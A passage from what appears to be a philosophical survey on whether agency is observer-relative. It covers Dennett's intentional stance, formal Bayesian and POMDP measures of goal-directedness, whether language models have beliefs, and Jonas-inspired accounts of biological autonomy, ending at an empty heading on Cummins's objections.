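The example bears on Maturana's argument from structural determinism. In the Life world, the rule determines every change and nothing is hidden, yet an observer can still truly and usefully say that a region of the grid is about to take a queen. Maturana could reply that the chess is in the observer's interpretation of the gliders. But if she tried to interpret a random pattern of cells as chess, her predictions would soon fail.

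### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick put an extreme version of the worry about cleverer observers to Dennett. In his example, Martians understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so predict closing share prices days ahead, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. If we don't have beliefs from the Martians' point of view, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on the observer's limitations.

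Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that he could have placed the order with countless other movements and the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett also imagines a Martian in a predicting contest with a human. They watch Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after tracing every particle on the route, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

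Dennett points out a flaw in his own story, which is that a Martian who bets with someone already treats that person as having beliefs and wanting to win. He thinks the Martians could fail to apply the intentional stance to us but could not lack it altogether, since beings who observe, predict and communicate must apply it to themselves.

The reply only partly succeeds. A Martian with unlimited computing power could also work out correctly what would have happened if the broker had used a different finger or ordered a different number of shares. He would lack the short generalisation that covers all these cases, but whether that counts as missing a fact depends on whether such generalisations are part of the world. Dennett compares them to the generalisation that many different devices can serve as a spark plug, fitting the socket and running the engine. Someone who doesn't know this has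 not understood engines. This seems right to me about engines, and it is hard to see why people should be different.

Dennett disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance gave us no predictive power we didn't already have, but by the same test the Martians, who can already predict everything, would disqualify us. The compression test in *Real Patterns* avoids this problem because it compares the lengths of descriptions, regardless of what the observer already knows. "It stays where it is" is enough to describe the lectern, and adding a belief and a desire makes the description longer. For a thermostat, "on when cold, off when warm" is about as short as the intentional description. For the stockbroker, there is no comparably short substitute. The differences between the lectern, the thermostat and the stockbroker therefore don't depend on how clever the observer is, though the test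 sets no threshold for how much shorter the intentional description must be for something to count as an agent. Researchers have since tried to calculate such comparisons using Bayesian probability.

### A table that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Its programmers have worked out a sensible reply to everything anyone might say, so the machine does no reasoning of its own. Yet we could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we could predict a thoughtful person.

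Dennett partly answers this with his point about combinatorial explosion. Adding ten per cent more inputs to a system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. If a speaker could say any of a thousand things at each of twenty turns, the table would have to cover 10<sup>60</sup> conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything compact and fast that keeps up a conversation must therefore work some other way. Dennett infers that the test of prediction, though it looks shallow, in practice severely constrains what goes on inside a believer.

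This shows that we needn't fear meeting Block's machine, but not what we should say about it. It would be a believer by Dennett's definition, and it would also pass the compression test, since "it says what a sensible person would say" is much shorter than the table. A defender can accept this and add that the pattern comes from whoever thought of all those replies. But then the reasoning belongs to the programmers, much as the goal of keeping the room warm may belong to the people who bought the thermostat. Successful prediction can therefore show that there is reasoning behind a system's behaviour without showing whose it is.

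### Does Dennett think that beliefs are real?

Critics have long complained that Dennett wavers between realism, on which beliefs are really there, and instrumentalism, on which they are only tools for prediction. When he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, one critic objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it between the views of Jerry Fodor, who required matching structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Against Rorty, he remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns to others, but nobody has by betting on them.

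He does leave something to the beholder, though. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella in different ways. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they are right on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's interpretation was better. Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be real, that no deeper fact decides between them, and that "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

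This is a version of claim (b), that the verdict depends on the observer's choices, applied to particular beliefs and intentions. Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent, but they might disagree about her actions, since a knocked-over glass could be spite in one interpretation and noise in the other. Dennett can consistently hold that there is a fact about whether any such pattern exists but no fact about which of two good patterns to use. But he declines to say whether the result is realism or instrumentalism. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes counting a pattern as present only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into it. This would exclude patterns that an ingenious interpreter has largely invented.

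### Ismael's ship and the termites

The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks Dennett has overlooked a difference in kind between self-governing and self-organising systems. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael, 2010) describes a ship on which no crew member has a plan for the whole voyage. Some of the crew take readings, and others plot the ship's position on a map. The officers compare that position with the destination and issue commands, the ship moves, and the cycle starts again. Ismael calls the ship self-governing. A termite colony builds elaborate structures and stores food, but each termite responds to its immediate surroundings and nothing in the colony corresponds to the map, so Ismael calls it merely self-organising.

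Ismael argues that the map makes a practical difference. The same gust of wind can lead to different commands, depending on where the ship is and where it is going, whereas a colony under the same conditions behaves in more or less the same way each time. A self-governing system also has a central point that outsiders can address. A legislature that wants a chain of shops to stop selling bullets can write to head office, but an ant colony has no head office. Ismael concludes that talk of goals and deliberation is literally true of self-governing systems, as a high-level description of what produces their behaviour, but is only a way of speaking when applied to termites. Dennett, whom she quotes, denies that there is any principled threshold between the literal cases and the "as if" ones.

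Dennett could accept everything Ismael says about ships and termites and still keep his continuum. The intentional stance will support far more predictions about a system with a map than about one without, so his own test would distinguish them. He could also ask how we know that something is a map, since Ismael allows that it may be spread through the whole system. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that an internal feature counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. If so, we have to take the intentional stance toward a system before we can identify its map.

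Ismael has the stronger position on one point. She requires the map to help steer the ship, which is a causal condition that an engineer could test by altering the map. That gives her an answer to Block's machine, which doesn't steer by any such map. But her criterion gives odd results. She counts a missile that navigates by satellite as self-governing, but the bacterium seems not to qualify, since Cummins describes it as having one sensor and no map. She regards self-governance as at best a precursor of the richer intentionality that people have.

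### Language models

Philosophers disagree about what the stance implies for large language models. It helps to treat such a system as knowing things and trying to answer a question, and few people could predict its replies from its code. Some take this as a sign of real agency. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that Dennett's account leaves agency largely "in the eye of the beholder", because it defines an agent as whatever we can usefully interpret as one. He proposes treating the stance's success as evidence of agency instead, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can't explain a system well without crediting it with goals and beliefs, we have good reason to think that it has them.

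List considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers when a prompt is reworded, which would suggest that it has no stable beliefs. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs about the world might well help a system predict text, so whether a model has them is largely an empirical question. List doesn't try to settle it for current systems. He also discusses Martela, who goes further, arguing that agents built on language models already have a functional kind of free will.

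Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, draw the opposite lesson, that the stance is a practical strategy and implies nothing about what a system is really like. They find no strong evidence that language models have the agency we ascribe to them. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. An early example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that users credited with understanding because of superficial cues. Experiments have shown that people see pursuit and fear even in moving triangles.

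The warning is sound, but it applies to impressions, whereas Dennett's test is prediction. Someone who expected ELIZA to act on what it had supposedly understood would soon have been disappointed, so by Dennett's standard the impression that it understood was mistaken. Dennett also thinks that the stance implies something about the system. He says in *True Believers* that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable by this strategy. One can reject that, as Freire and colleagues in effect do, but one then needs a separate argument for what more is required.

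Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, considers it a category mistake to ascribe agency to a language model, because only the human side of a conversation undertakes commitments and answers for them. He thinks more capable models would not change this, since behaviour alone could not give a system a place in the practice of holding one another to account. Dennett also asks more of a person than of an intentional system, including the ability to take the intentional stance towards others in return. But he would deny that a system must be answerable to anyone to have beliefs and goals. He describes a clam, which nobody holds to account, as keeping its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed.

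## Calculating agency from an observer's standpoint

Dennett left open which other descriptions the intentional one has to outperform, and by how much. Researchers have since tried to fill in these details. Some compare how well different descriptions predict what a system does. Others check whether a system's workings fit any description in terms of beliefs and goals. Both approaches need an observer who makes choices, but her choices appear in the equations, so we can calculate how much the result depends on them.

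### Devices and agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) define agency relative to an observer. They think anyone can describe any physical system as either a device or an agent. Describing it as a device means stating which outputs follow which inputs, while describing it as an agent means stating a goal and assuming that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. They then ask how much sense each description makes to a particular observer, whom they imagine as a machine that uses Bayes' theorem to revise probabilities in light of evidence.

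A system can react mechanically to its inputs and still count as an agent on this definition. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching through possible future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

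The observer doesn't know which device or which goal she might be dealing with. She therefore considers many of each, gives each one a weight, and averages the probabilities they assign to the path she has seen. If she starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

where P(path | agent) is the probability that an agent would have produced that path.

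Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this experiment, a device responds only to its own last move and what is in the square ahead, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The observer starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4 in each situation. If the triangle keeps turning left in one of them, she raises the probability of left to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on, so she soon learns a simple habit.

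An agent, by contrast, wants to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square and assumes that the triangle usually makes one of them. She doesn't know how often it makes mistakes, so she averages over all possible error rates.

The results are negative log likelihoods, each being the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the whole path, with the minus sign dropped. Lower scores are better, and a lead of one unit (a nat) multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column converts the scores into odds for an observer who started with even odds.

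| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | roughly 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | roughly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | roughly 100 billion to 1 for a device |
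| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would have been unlikely to get there.

For the random path, the formula makes the triangle 92 per cent likely to be a device, because it assumes that every path comes from a device or an agent. Yet giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either description. A high probability therefore means only that one description did better than the other. Dennett's compression test would have found no pattern in the path.

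### How much the observer contributes

The observer's starting odds matter, but enough evidence can outweigh them. The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or 944 to 1. Suppose a more sceptical observer starts out believing that only one moving triangle in a thousand is an agent, which puts her odds at 999 to 1 against. After the same run, her odds are about even, and she puts the probability of an agent at 49 per cent. If she then sees something else that favours an agent just as strongly, her odds rise to about 900 to 1 in favour. Two observers who disagree only about the starting odds will come to agree if they watch for long enough and the evidence keeps favouring the same description.

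The list of possible goals also affects the result. With four balloons, each goal gets a quarter of the weight. If the observer had considered 4,000 equally likely goals, and only one predicted the path well, that goal would have had a thousandth of its former weight and the lead of 944 to 1 would have vanished. Leaving goals off the list can matter too. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but their observer couldn't have said so because she considered only goals of reaching a balloon. Adding wall avoidance to the list would probably not have changed the verdict, though. Away from the walls, nearly every move avoids them, so that goal does little to predict the triangle's next move, whereas a simple rule for turning predicts it well.

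The observer's idea of an agent makes the biggest difference. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device description scores 64.49, the description of an agent that may change its goal scores 30.30, and the description of an agent that may not scores 92.14. Two observers can therefore watch the same path, calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One who allows for changes of goal will put the odds at roughly 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent, while one who doesn't will put them at roughly a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

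Calculation can settle part of this disagreement. An observer who included both kinds of agent in her calculation would find that the kind that can change its goal predicts this path far better. Allowing for such changes also worsens her predictions only slightly when none occur, by at most about 4.6 nats over a hundred steps. But she can't determine from the path whether something that changes its goals should count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues say that it should as long as the changes are rare. Without such a limit, one could describe any path as a series of goals that each lasted for one step.

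Their more general theory also has trouble separating agents from devices. In it, an observer considers every device that a computer program could simulate and gives longer programs less weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth as much. One of these programs is a general planner, which takes a goal and works out the best moves. If we can describe something as an agent, we can therefore also describe it as a device that consists of the planner and a goal. However long the observer watches, the device description need never be worse by more than the length of the planner, which depends partly on the programming language she uses.

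Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs, such as planners, that take a long time to run. But the penalty would not count the time their agents spend planning, so it might make everything look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length counted for each goal. Nothing about the triangle determines the size of this correction. It is also unclear whether the planner should count as a rival to the agent description, since many people would say a device is an agent if it works out how to reach a goal and then does so.

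### Scoring a single goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, without also modelling the system as a device. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and sees cheese to its left or right. Guessing its direction by coin toss gives an average log probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times out of ten, the best prediction based on its wanting cheese gives −0.50, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead.

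This measure gives a degree of goal-directedness for each goal, but it cannot show that a goal is unnecessary. The rule "turn towards the cheese" predicts the perfect mouse's behaviour as well as the goal does. Orseau and colleagues' observer would compare the rule with the goal, whereas this measure compares the goal only with chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so moving at random is as good as pursuing the goal. This is not much of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues, because if every move serves a goal equally well, the goal predicts no move better than chance and the mouse scores zero.

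A stronger objection from Rajcic and Søgaard is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves in the grid. An experimenter could separate some of them by replacing the cheese with another food, but she would first have to think of the alternative goals.

### Consistent beliefs and goals

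The second approach starts mostly from a system's internal workings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is an agent. Systems that behave alike can work very differently inside, and a brain is no less capable of agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions.

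Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know a machine's internal states and how its inputs change them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one has to act well without seeing the full state of the world. They ask whether we can consistently describe the machine as solving such a problem. The observer has to supply three things:

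- an imagined world, with hidden states that respond to the machine's outputs and produce its inputs
- a map that assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine, where a belief is a set of probabilities for the hidden states
- a goal, expressed as rewards.

This interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, whenever an input moves the machine into a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' theorem gives from the old belief and the input. Second, the machine's output must be the best action for the goal, given the belief assigned to its current state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the interpretation together an "agent", which makes the observer's contribution part of the agent.

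Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) had already worked out the condition on beliefs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. One of their examples is a machine that only counts. It receives two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails, and adds one for each head and subtracts one for each tail. We can interpret it as trying to find out which of two coins somebody is tossing, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four. If it starts at zero and considers both coins equally likely, a count of k means odds of 3<sup>k</sup> to 1 in favour of the first coin. At a count of two, the odds are 9 to 1. Another head is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second, so Bayes' theorem raises the odds to 27 to 1, which is what a count of three means.

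This machine has beliefs but no goal. We could turn it into one of Biehl and Virgo's agents by adding a lamp that shows "heads" when the count is zero or more and "tails" when the count is below zero, and by giving the machine the goal of predicting the next toss. The lamp then always shows the best guess, or one of two equally good ones.

But we could also have chosen one coin that lands heads nine times in ten and another that does so one time in ten. A count of two would then mean odds of 81 to 1, and a further head would multiply them by nine. This interpretation is just as consistent, and the lamp still shows the best guess. At a count of two, the first interpretation assigns the machine 90 per cent confidence, while this one assigns it nearly 99 per cent. The machine stores only the count, so nothing inside it favours either interpretation.

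An interpretation of a machine can be consistent with its behaviour without being true of its surroundings. Suppose a thermostat switches on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. Everything it does fits the interpretation that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes its switch controls a heater. Its behaviour also fits the interpretation that it wants the room to be as far from 20 degrees as possible and believes its switch controls a cooler. Under the second interpretation, it switches the cooler on when the room is cold to make it colder, and off when the room is warm to let it get warmer.

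Anyone who traces the wire to the boiler can reject the second interpretation if she requires the beliefs to be correct. Biehl and Virgo require only that they be consistent, because someone can reason well from a mistaken picture of the world, and a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail. But this also lets an observer attribute a strange goal to a system by choosing beliefs, however strange, that make its behavior fit that goal.

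The requirement does exclude some interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can go from any state to any other on any input, it must have the same belief in all of them, so we cannot interpret it as learning anything. This is because if one input can lead from the same starting point to two different states, both must carry the belief that Bayes' theorem gives for that input, as long as the machine didn't consider the input impossible. If the input can lead to every state, they must all carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues add that whether a machine fits a given interpretation is in principle an empirical question, though we can't use experiments on its internal workings to choose between two interpretations that both fit.

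### When everything can count as rational

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, apply the idea of consistency to behaviour alone. They describe a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She attributes to the system an imagined environment in which it may or may not succeed at each step. The attribution is permissible if no other way of behaving would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once.

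Every system passes this test, because the theorist can always imagine an environment where success doesn't depend on what the system does. A stricter test excludes these trivial cases by requiring that no other behaviour does as well as the system's own. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system still passes, because the theorist can imagine an environment in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. Systems that behave randomly fail, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is as good as possible, so are the policies it contains. The stricter test therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones rather than agents from non-agents.

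*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, says that this calls into question whether anyone could distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only agents are optimal for some goal. But Orseau and colleagues can reply that their general theory gives simpler goals more weight. The goal "do exactly what this stone does" has to include a full description of what the stone does, so it is no shorter than the device description and has no advantage over it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to tell which permissible attributions are better, and they doubt that such contrived beliefs would ever help to explain a real agent.

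Another of their examples shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. On its first move, a system either succeeds and enters environment X or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. It enters X nine times out of ten. To succeed from X it must do A, and to succeed from Y it must do B. It needs to succeed only once, and if it is in X it already has, so it should always do B.

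A theorist who sees the system do B might say that it believes it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X but sees no value in succeeding twice. McGregor and colleagues show that both attributions are permissible. Under the first, the system updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded, even though it has no such information, while under the second it updates them in the ordinary way. The theorist can therefore know everything about how the system would behave and still not know which environment it thinks it is in.

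### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Researchers have since built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the claim that allows for these cases by bringing in an observer.

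In this model, an agent and an environment affect each other in deterministic steps. The observer chooses a good set, the combined states of the two that she regards as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one regulating set, a group of combined states that the pair never leaves once it is in it. The observer then interprets each internal state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the regulating set.

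A toy thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off once the room reaches 22 degrees and on once it falls to 20. The good set is everything from 19 to 25 degrees. If the thermostat starts in the "on" state at 20 degrees, the room goes to 21, 22, 21 and 20, and then the cycle repeats. These four steps form a regulating set. An observer who uses it can say that when the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, it believes the room is at 21 or 22.

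These beliefs change as they should. If the thermostat is on and believes that the room is at 20 or 21, it should expect 21 or 22 after the next step. A reading of 22 rules out 21 and switches the thermostat off. In the off state, it believes that the room is at 21 or 22, so it no longer knows which, but the theorem allows this loss of information.

A larger regulating set would work just as well. The room also stays within the good set if the thermostat starts "on" anywhere from 19 to 24 degrees, or "off" anywhere from 20 to 25. An observer who uses this set will attribute much vaguer beliefs to the thermostat, even though she is watching the same device in the same room and attributing the same goal to it. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that the norms and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself" and that another observer might attribute different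 ones.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way. This is not very surprising, because they define the beliefs from the regulating set and, as they say, the beliefs are that set in disguise. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and questions witnesses. They think the difference lies in how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet have a way to measure this.

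### What each approach asks of the observer

Orseau and colleagues' observer can work from a single path without knowing anything about the inside of the system. But she has to know the layout of the grid to calculate the best moves, and she has to decide what devices can sense, which goals are possible and how much weight to give each. She then gets a probability that changes with the evidence, as well as predictions that may turn out to be wrong.

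Biehl and Virgo's observer doesn't need any of these weights, but she must know the machine's internal workings completely. That is feasible for a small program but not for a bacterium. She can check whether an interpretation is consistent, but not whether it is worth using. The two approaches could therefore complement each other. An interpretation may be consistent but useless for prediction, as with the doorstop, or useful but only roughly consistent, as with any animal that makes mistakes.

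In both cases, someone has already decided where the system ends, which is one of the choices in Abel and colleagues' frame. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system, and Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose inputs and outputs are given. Once the observer has made all her choices, though, the answer doesn't depend on her opinion, and she can get the odds wrong or think that an interpretation is consistent when it is not.

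Virgo and colleagues consider three ways of doing without the observer's choices. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together. One could give each choice a numerical score, although someone would then have to choose the scoring rule. Or one could argue on biological grounds that some goals are more fundamental than others, as enactivists do for an organism's maintenance of itself. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might then be all the states in which the system still exists. That can't be enough by itself, because a doorstop goes on existing without doing anything.

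## The opposing view: some systems are agents by their own organisation

An active bacterium has to keep its chemistry going or it falls apart, whereas a doorstop lasts without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas built his account of life on this difference. Many who now think some systems are agents by their own organisation have followed him.

### Jonas on metabolism

An organism uses food as fuel and also as material for building and continually replacing its own parts, including those that process the food. Jonas argues, in a passage from 1966 that Cummins quotes, that this makes a body unlike an engine, which stays the same while fuel passes through it. Metabolism is something the organism does that also continually makes the organism, and for this, Jonas says, "there is no analogue in the world of machines".

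If a garage replaced every part of a car over the years, people would have to decide whether it was still the same car. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas says that an artefact has an identity only because people who remember it grant it one, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". He held a similar view at least as early as the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, which describe even the smallest organism as having set itself apart from the world.

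Jonas then argues that organisms have an intrinsic goal, "to be", because they persist only through what they do, whereas a stone persists unless something destroys it. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, take up his phrase "needful freedom" for the organism's condition. The organism is free of any particular matter, since its form outlasts the matter it is made of at any one time, but it always needs new matter.

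Jonas thought metabolism replaces an organism's matter, except for its DNA and, in higher animals, its nerve cells. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, reject these exceptions and consider their correction consistent with the rest of his thought. His argument can hold with or without these exceptions, because a cell that repairs its DNA is maintaining itself even if it never replaces the whole molecule.

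The step from "it must do this to exist" to "existing is its goal" is harder to justify. A candle flame also persists only by burning, and its matter changes constantly. Cummins remarks that Jonas had only intuition to support his denial that such things are individuals. Other critics have accused Jonas of projecting human inwardness onto organisms. *Encounter and Otherness*, a critical study of his account of metabolism, argues that this charge is partly misguided but exposes ambiguities in what he says about our encounters with other living things.

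Di Paolo and Iizuka address a more general suspicion, that autonomy is "purely ascriptional" and will disappear when we look closely. If everything in a system obeys the laws of physics, the system seems unable to set any laws of its own. They reply that this ignores how physical processes can organise themselves and so constrain what happens next. They also say that we experience purpose in ourselves and others as reliably as we experience regularity in the physical world, and see no reason to call only one of them real. The first reply is better, because our experience of our own purposes may show that purposes exist, but not whether bacteria have them.

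### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues try to say what distinguishes an agent without relying on sympathy for living things. They start from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

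Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An observer can group almost anything together. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody works there, whereas the processes in a cell depend on each other. Barandiaran and colleagues count processes as one system if each depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. The cell depends on its supply of sugar, but the supply does not depend on the cell, so it is not part of the cell. A biologist can investigate these dependencies by blocking one reaction and seeing which others stop.

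Defenders of this view also argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This is a good reason to think that something marks itself off, but it doesn't show that bacteria do, since human observers may be the only things that can.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity. One could try to define this by asking whose energy drives the movement. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane uses its own energy, while a cell that bursts because water has flowed in does not. But a gliding bird travels on the wind's energy and steers with slight movements, and gliding seems to be something the bird does. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask which side changes the terms of the interaction:

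dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side's rate of change depends on both states. Q stands for the conditions under which the two affect each other, and p for some of those conditions. In the last equation, the agent's state changes p during some period T. The cliff diver's muscles, for example, change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely. The same muscle movements in a field would produce only a hop, so whether they produce a dive depends on the other conditions in Q.

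Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by its own standard, which it can fail to meet. In the simplest case, the standard comes from what the system needs to keep itself going. But Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit agency to metabolism. They think habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices might also sustain themselves and so have norms.

They apply the three conditions to five cases.

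| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

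A kitten's body has to stay within a certain range of temperatures. When its mother pulls it closer, the movement serves that norm, but the mother causes it. In passive osmosis, substances cross a cell's membrane until their concentrations balance, which may help the cell, but the cell does not direct the process. These judgements apply only to particular interactions, so a person who is not the agent of her tremor can still be an agent when she waves.

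A thermostat would not count as an agent on this view, because it doesn't produce or maintain its own parts and people choose its target temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if the only norms it meets are imposed from outside.

### What makes the bacterium an agent?

A bacterium swims by rotating thread-like flagella, and how often they reverse their rotation depends on what it senses. The cell builds its own sensors, flagella and membrane through reactions fed by the sugar it reaches by swimming, so swimming helps to maintain the cell. A thermostat stays intact if the heating fails, but a bacterium breaks down if it never finds food. An experimenter can establish this difference without attributing a goal to either.

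Barandiaran and colleagues concede to Maturana that the bacterium has no access to its own movement through space. It registers only a succession of rising and falling concentrations, which vary with the rotation of its flagella. They still think the bacterium itself regulates the concentrations it encounters, just as the submarine's navigator himself moved the levers.

Their verdict also depends on physiology. They specify a bacterium whose metabolism affects how it swims, and they require the whole agent to be involved. If one part of an organism follows a fixed norm regardless of what the rest is doing, they regard that part as an external constraint on the organism. The simplified bacterium in most discussions, which swims by a fixed rule, seems to contain such a part, so by their standard it might not be an agent. They leave a similar question about reflexes open. An advantage of their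 view is that biologists could settle such cases by experiment, but it also means that swimming towards sugar is not enough to make a bacterium an agent.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, doubts that self-maintenance is the right standard. An animal may have the goal of eating a particular insect, but it won't die if the insect escapes. If goals were whatever keeps a system in existence, a system would stop existing when it failed to reach its goal. This is a problem for a theory that equates goals with survival. It is less of a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who require only that a behaviour help to maintain some of the system's processes, and who allow success to come in degrees.

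Fulda's other objection is harder to answer. We can know that a bacterium needs sugar to survive without knowing what it would do if circumstances changed. We can work that out if we know its goal. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle is trying to catch it, so if the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left too.

A rival theory, which Fulda calls the ecological account and associates with Denis Walsh, defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach and maintain in varied conditions by drawing on a range of possible responses. A bacterium, for example, reaches sugar by combining straight runs with random tumbles, and it would have combined them differently if the sugar had been elsewhere. This account explains why a particular response was appropriate, but it does not describe the mechanism. Fulda proposes combining the two theories, so that patterns of behaviour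 define agency and self-maintaining organisation explains how organisms achieve it.

Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk all resist flowing to some degree, and physicists can study this resistance without following individual molecules, although the molecules produce it. The comparison helps the opponents of ascription because it gives an example of a property that we find only in large-scale behaviour but that does not depend on our description. Honey is viscous whether or not anyone watches it pour. Fulda accepts that the ecological account leaves borderline cases, as there are between fluids and solids, but borderline cases alone do not mean that observers decide which systems are agents.

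### Cummins's objections

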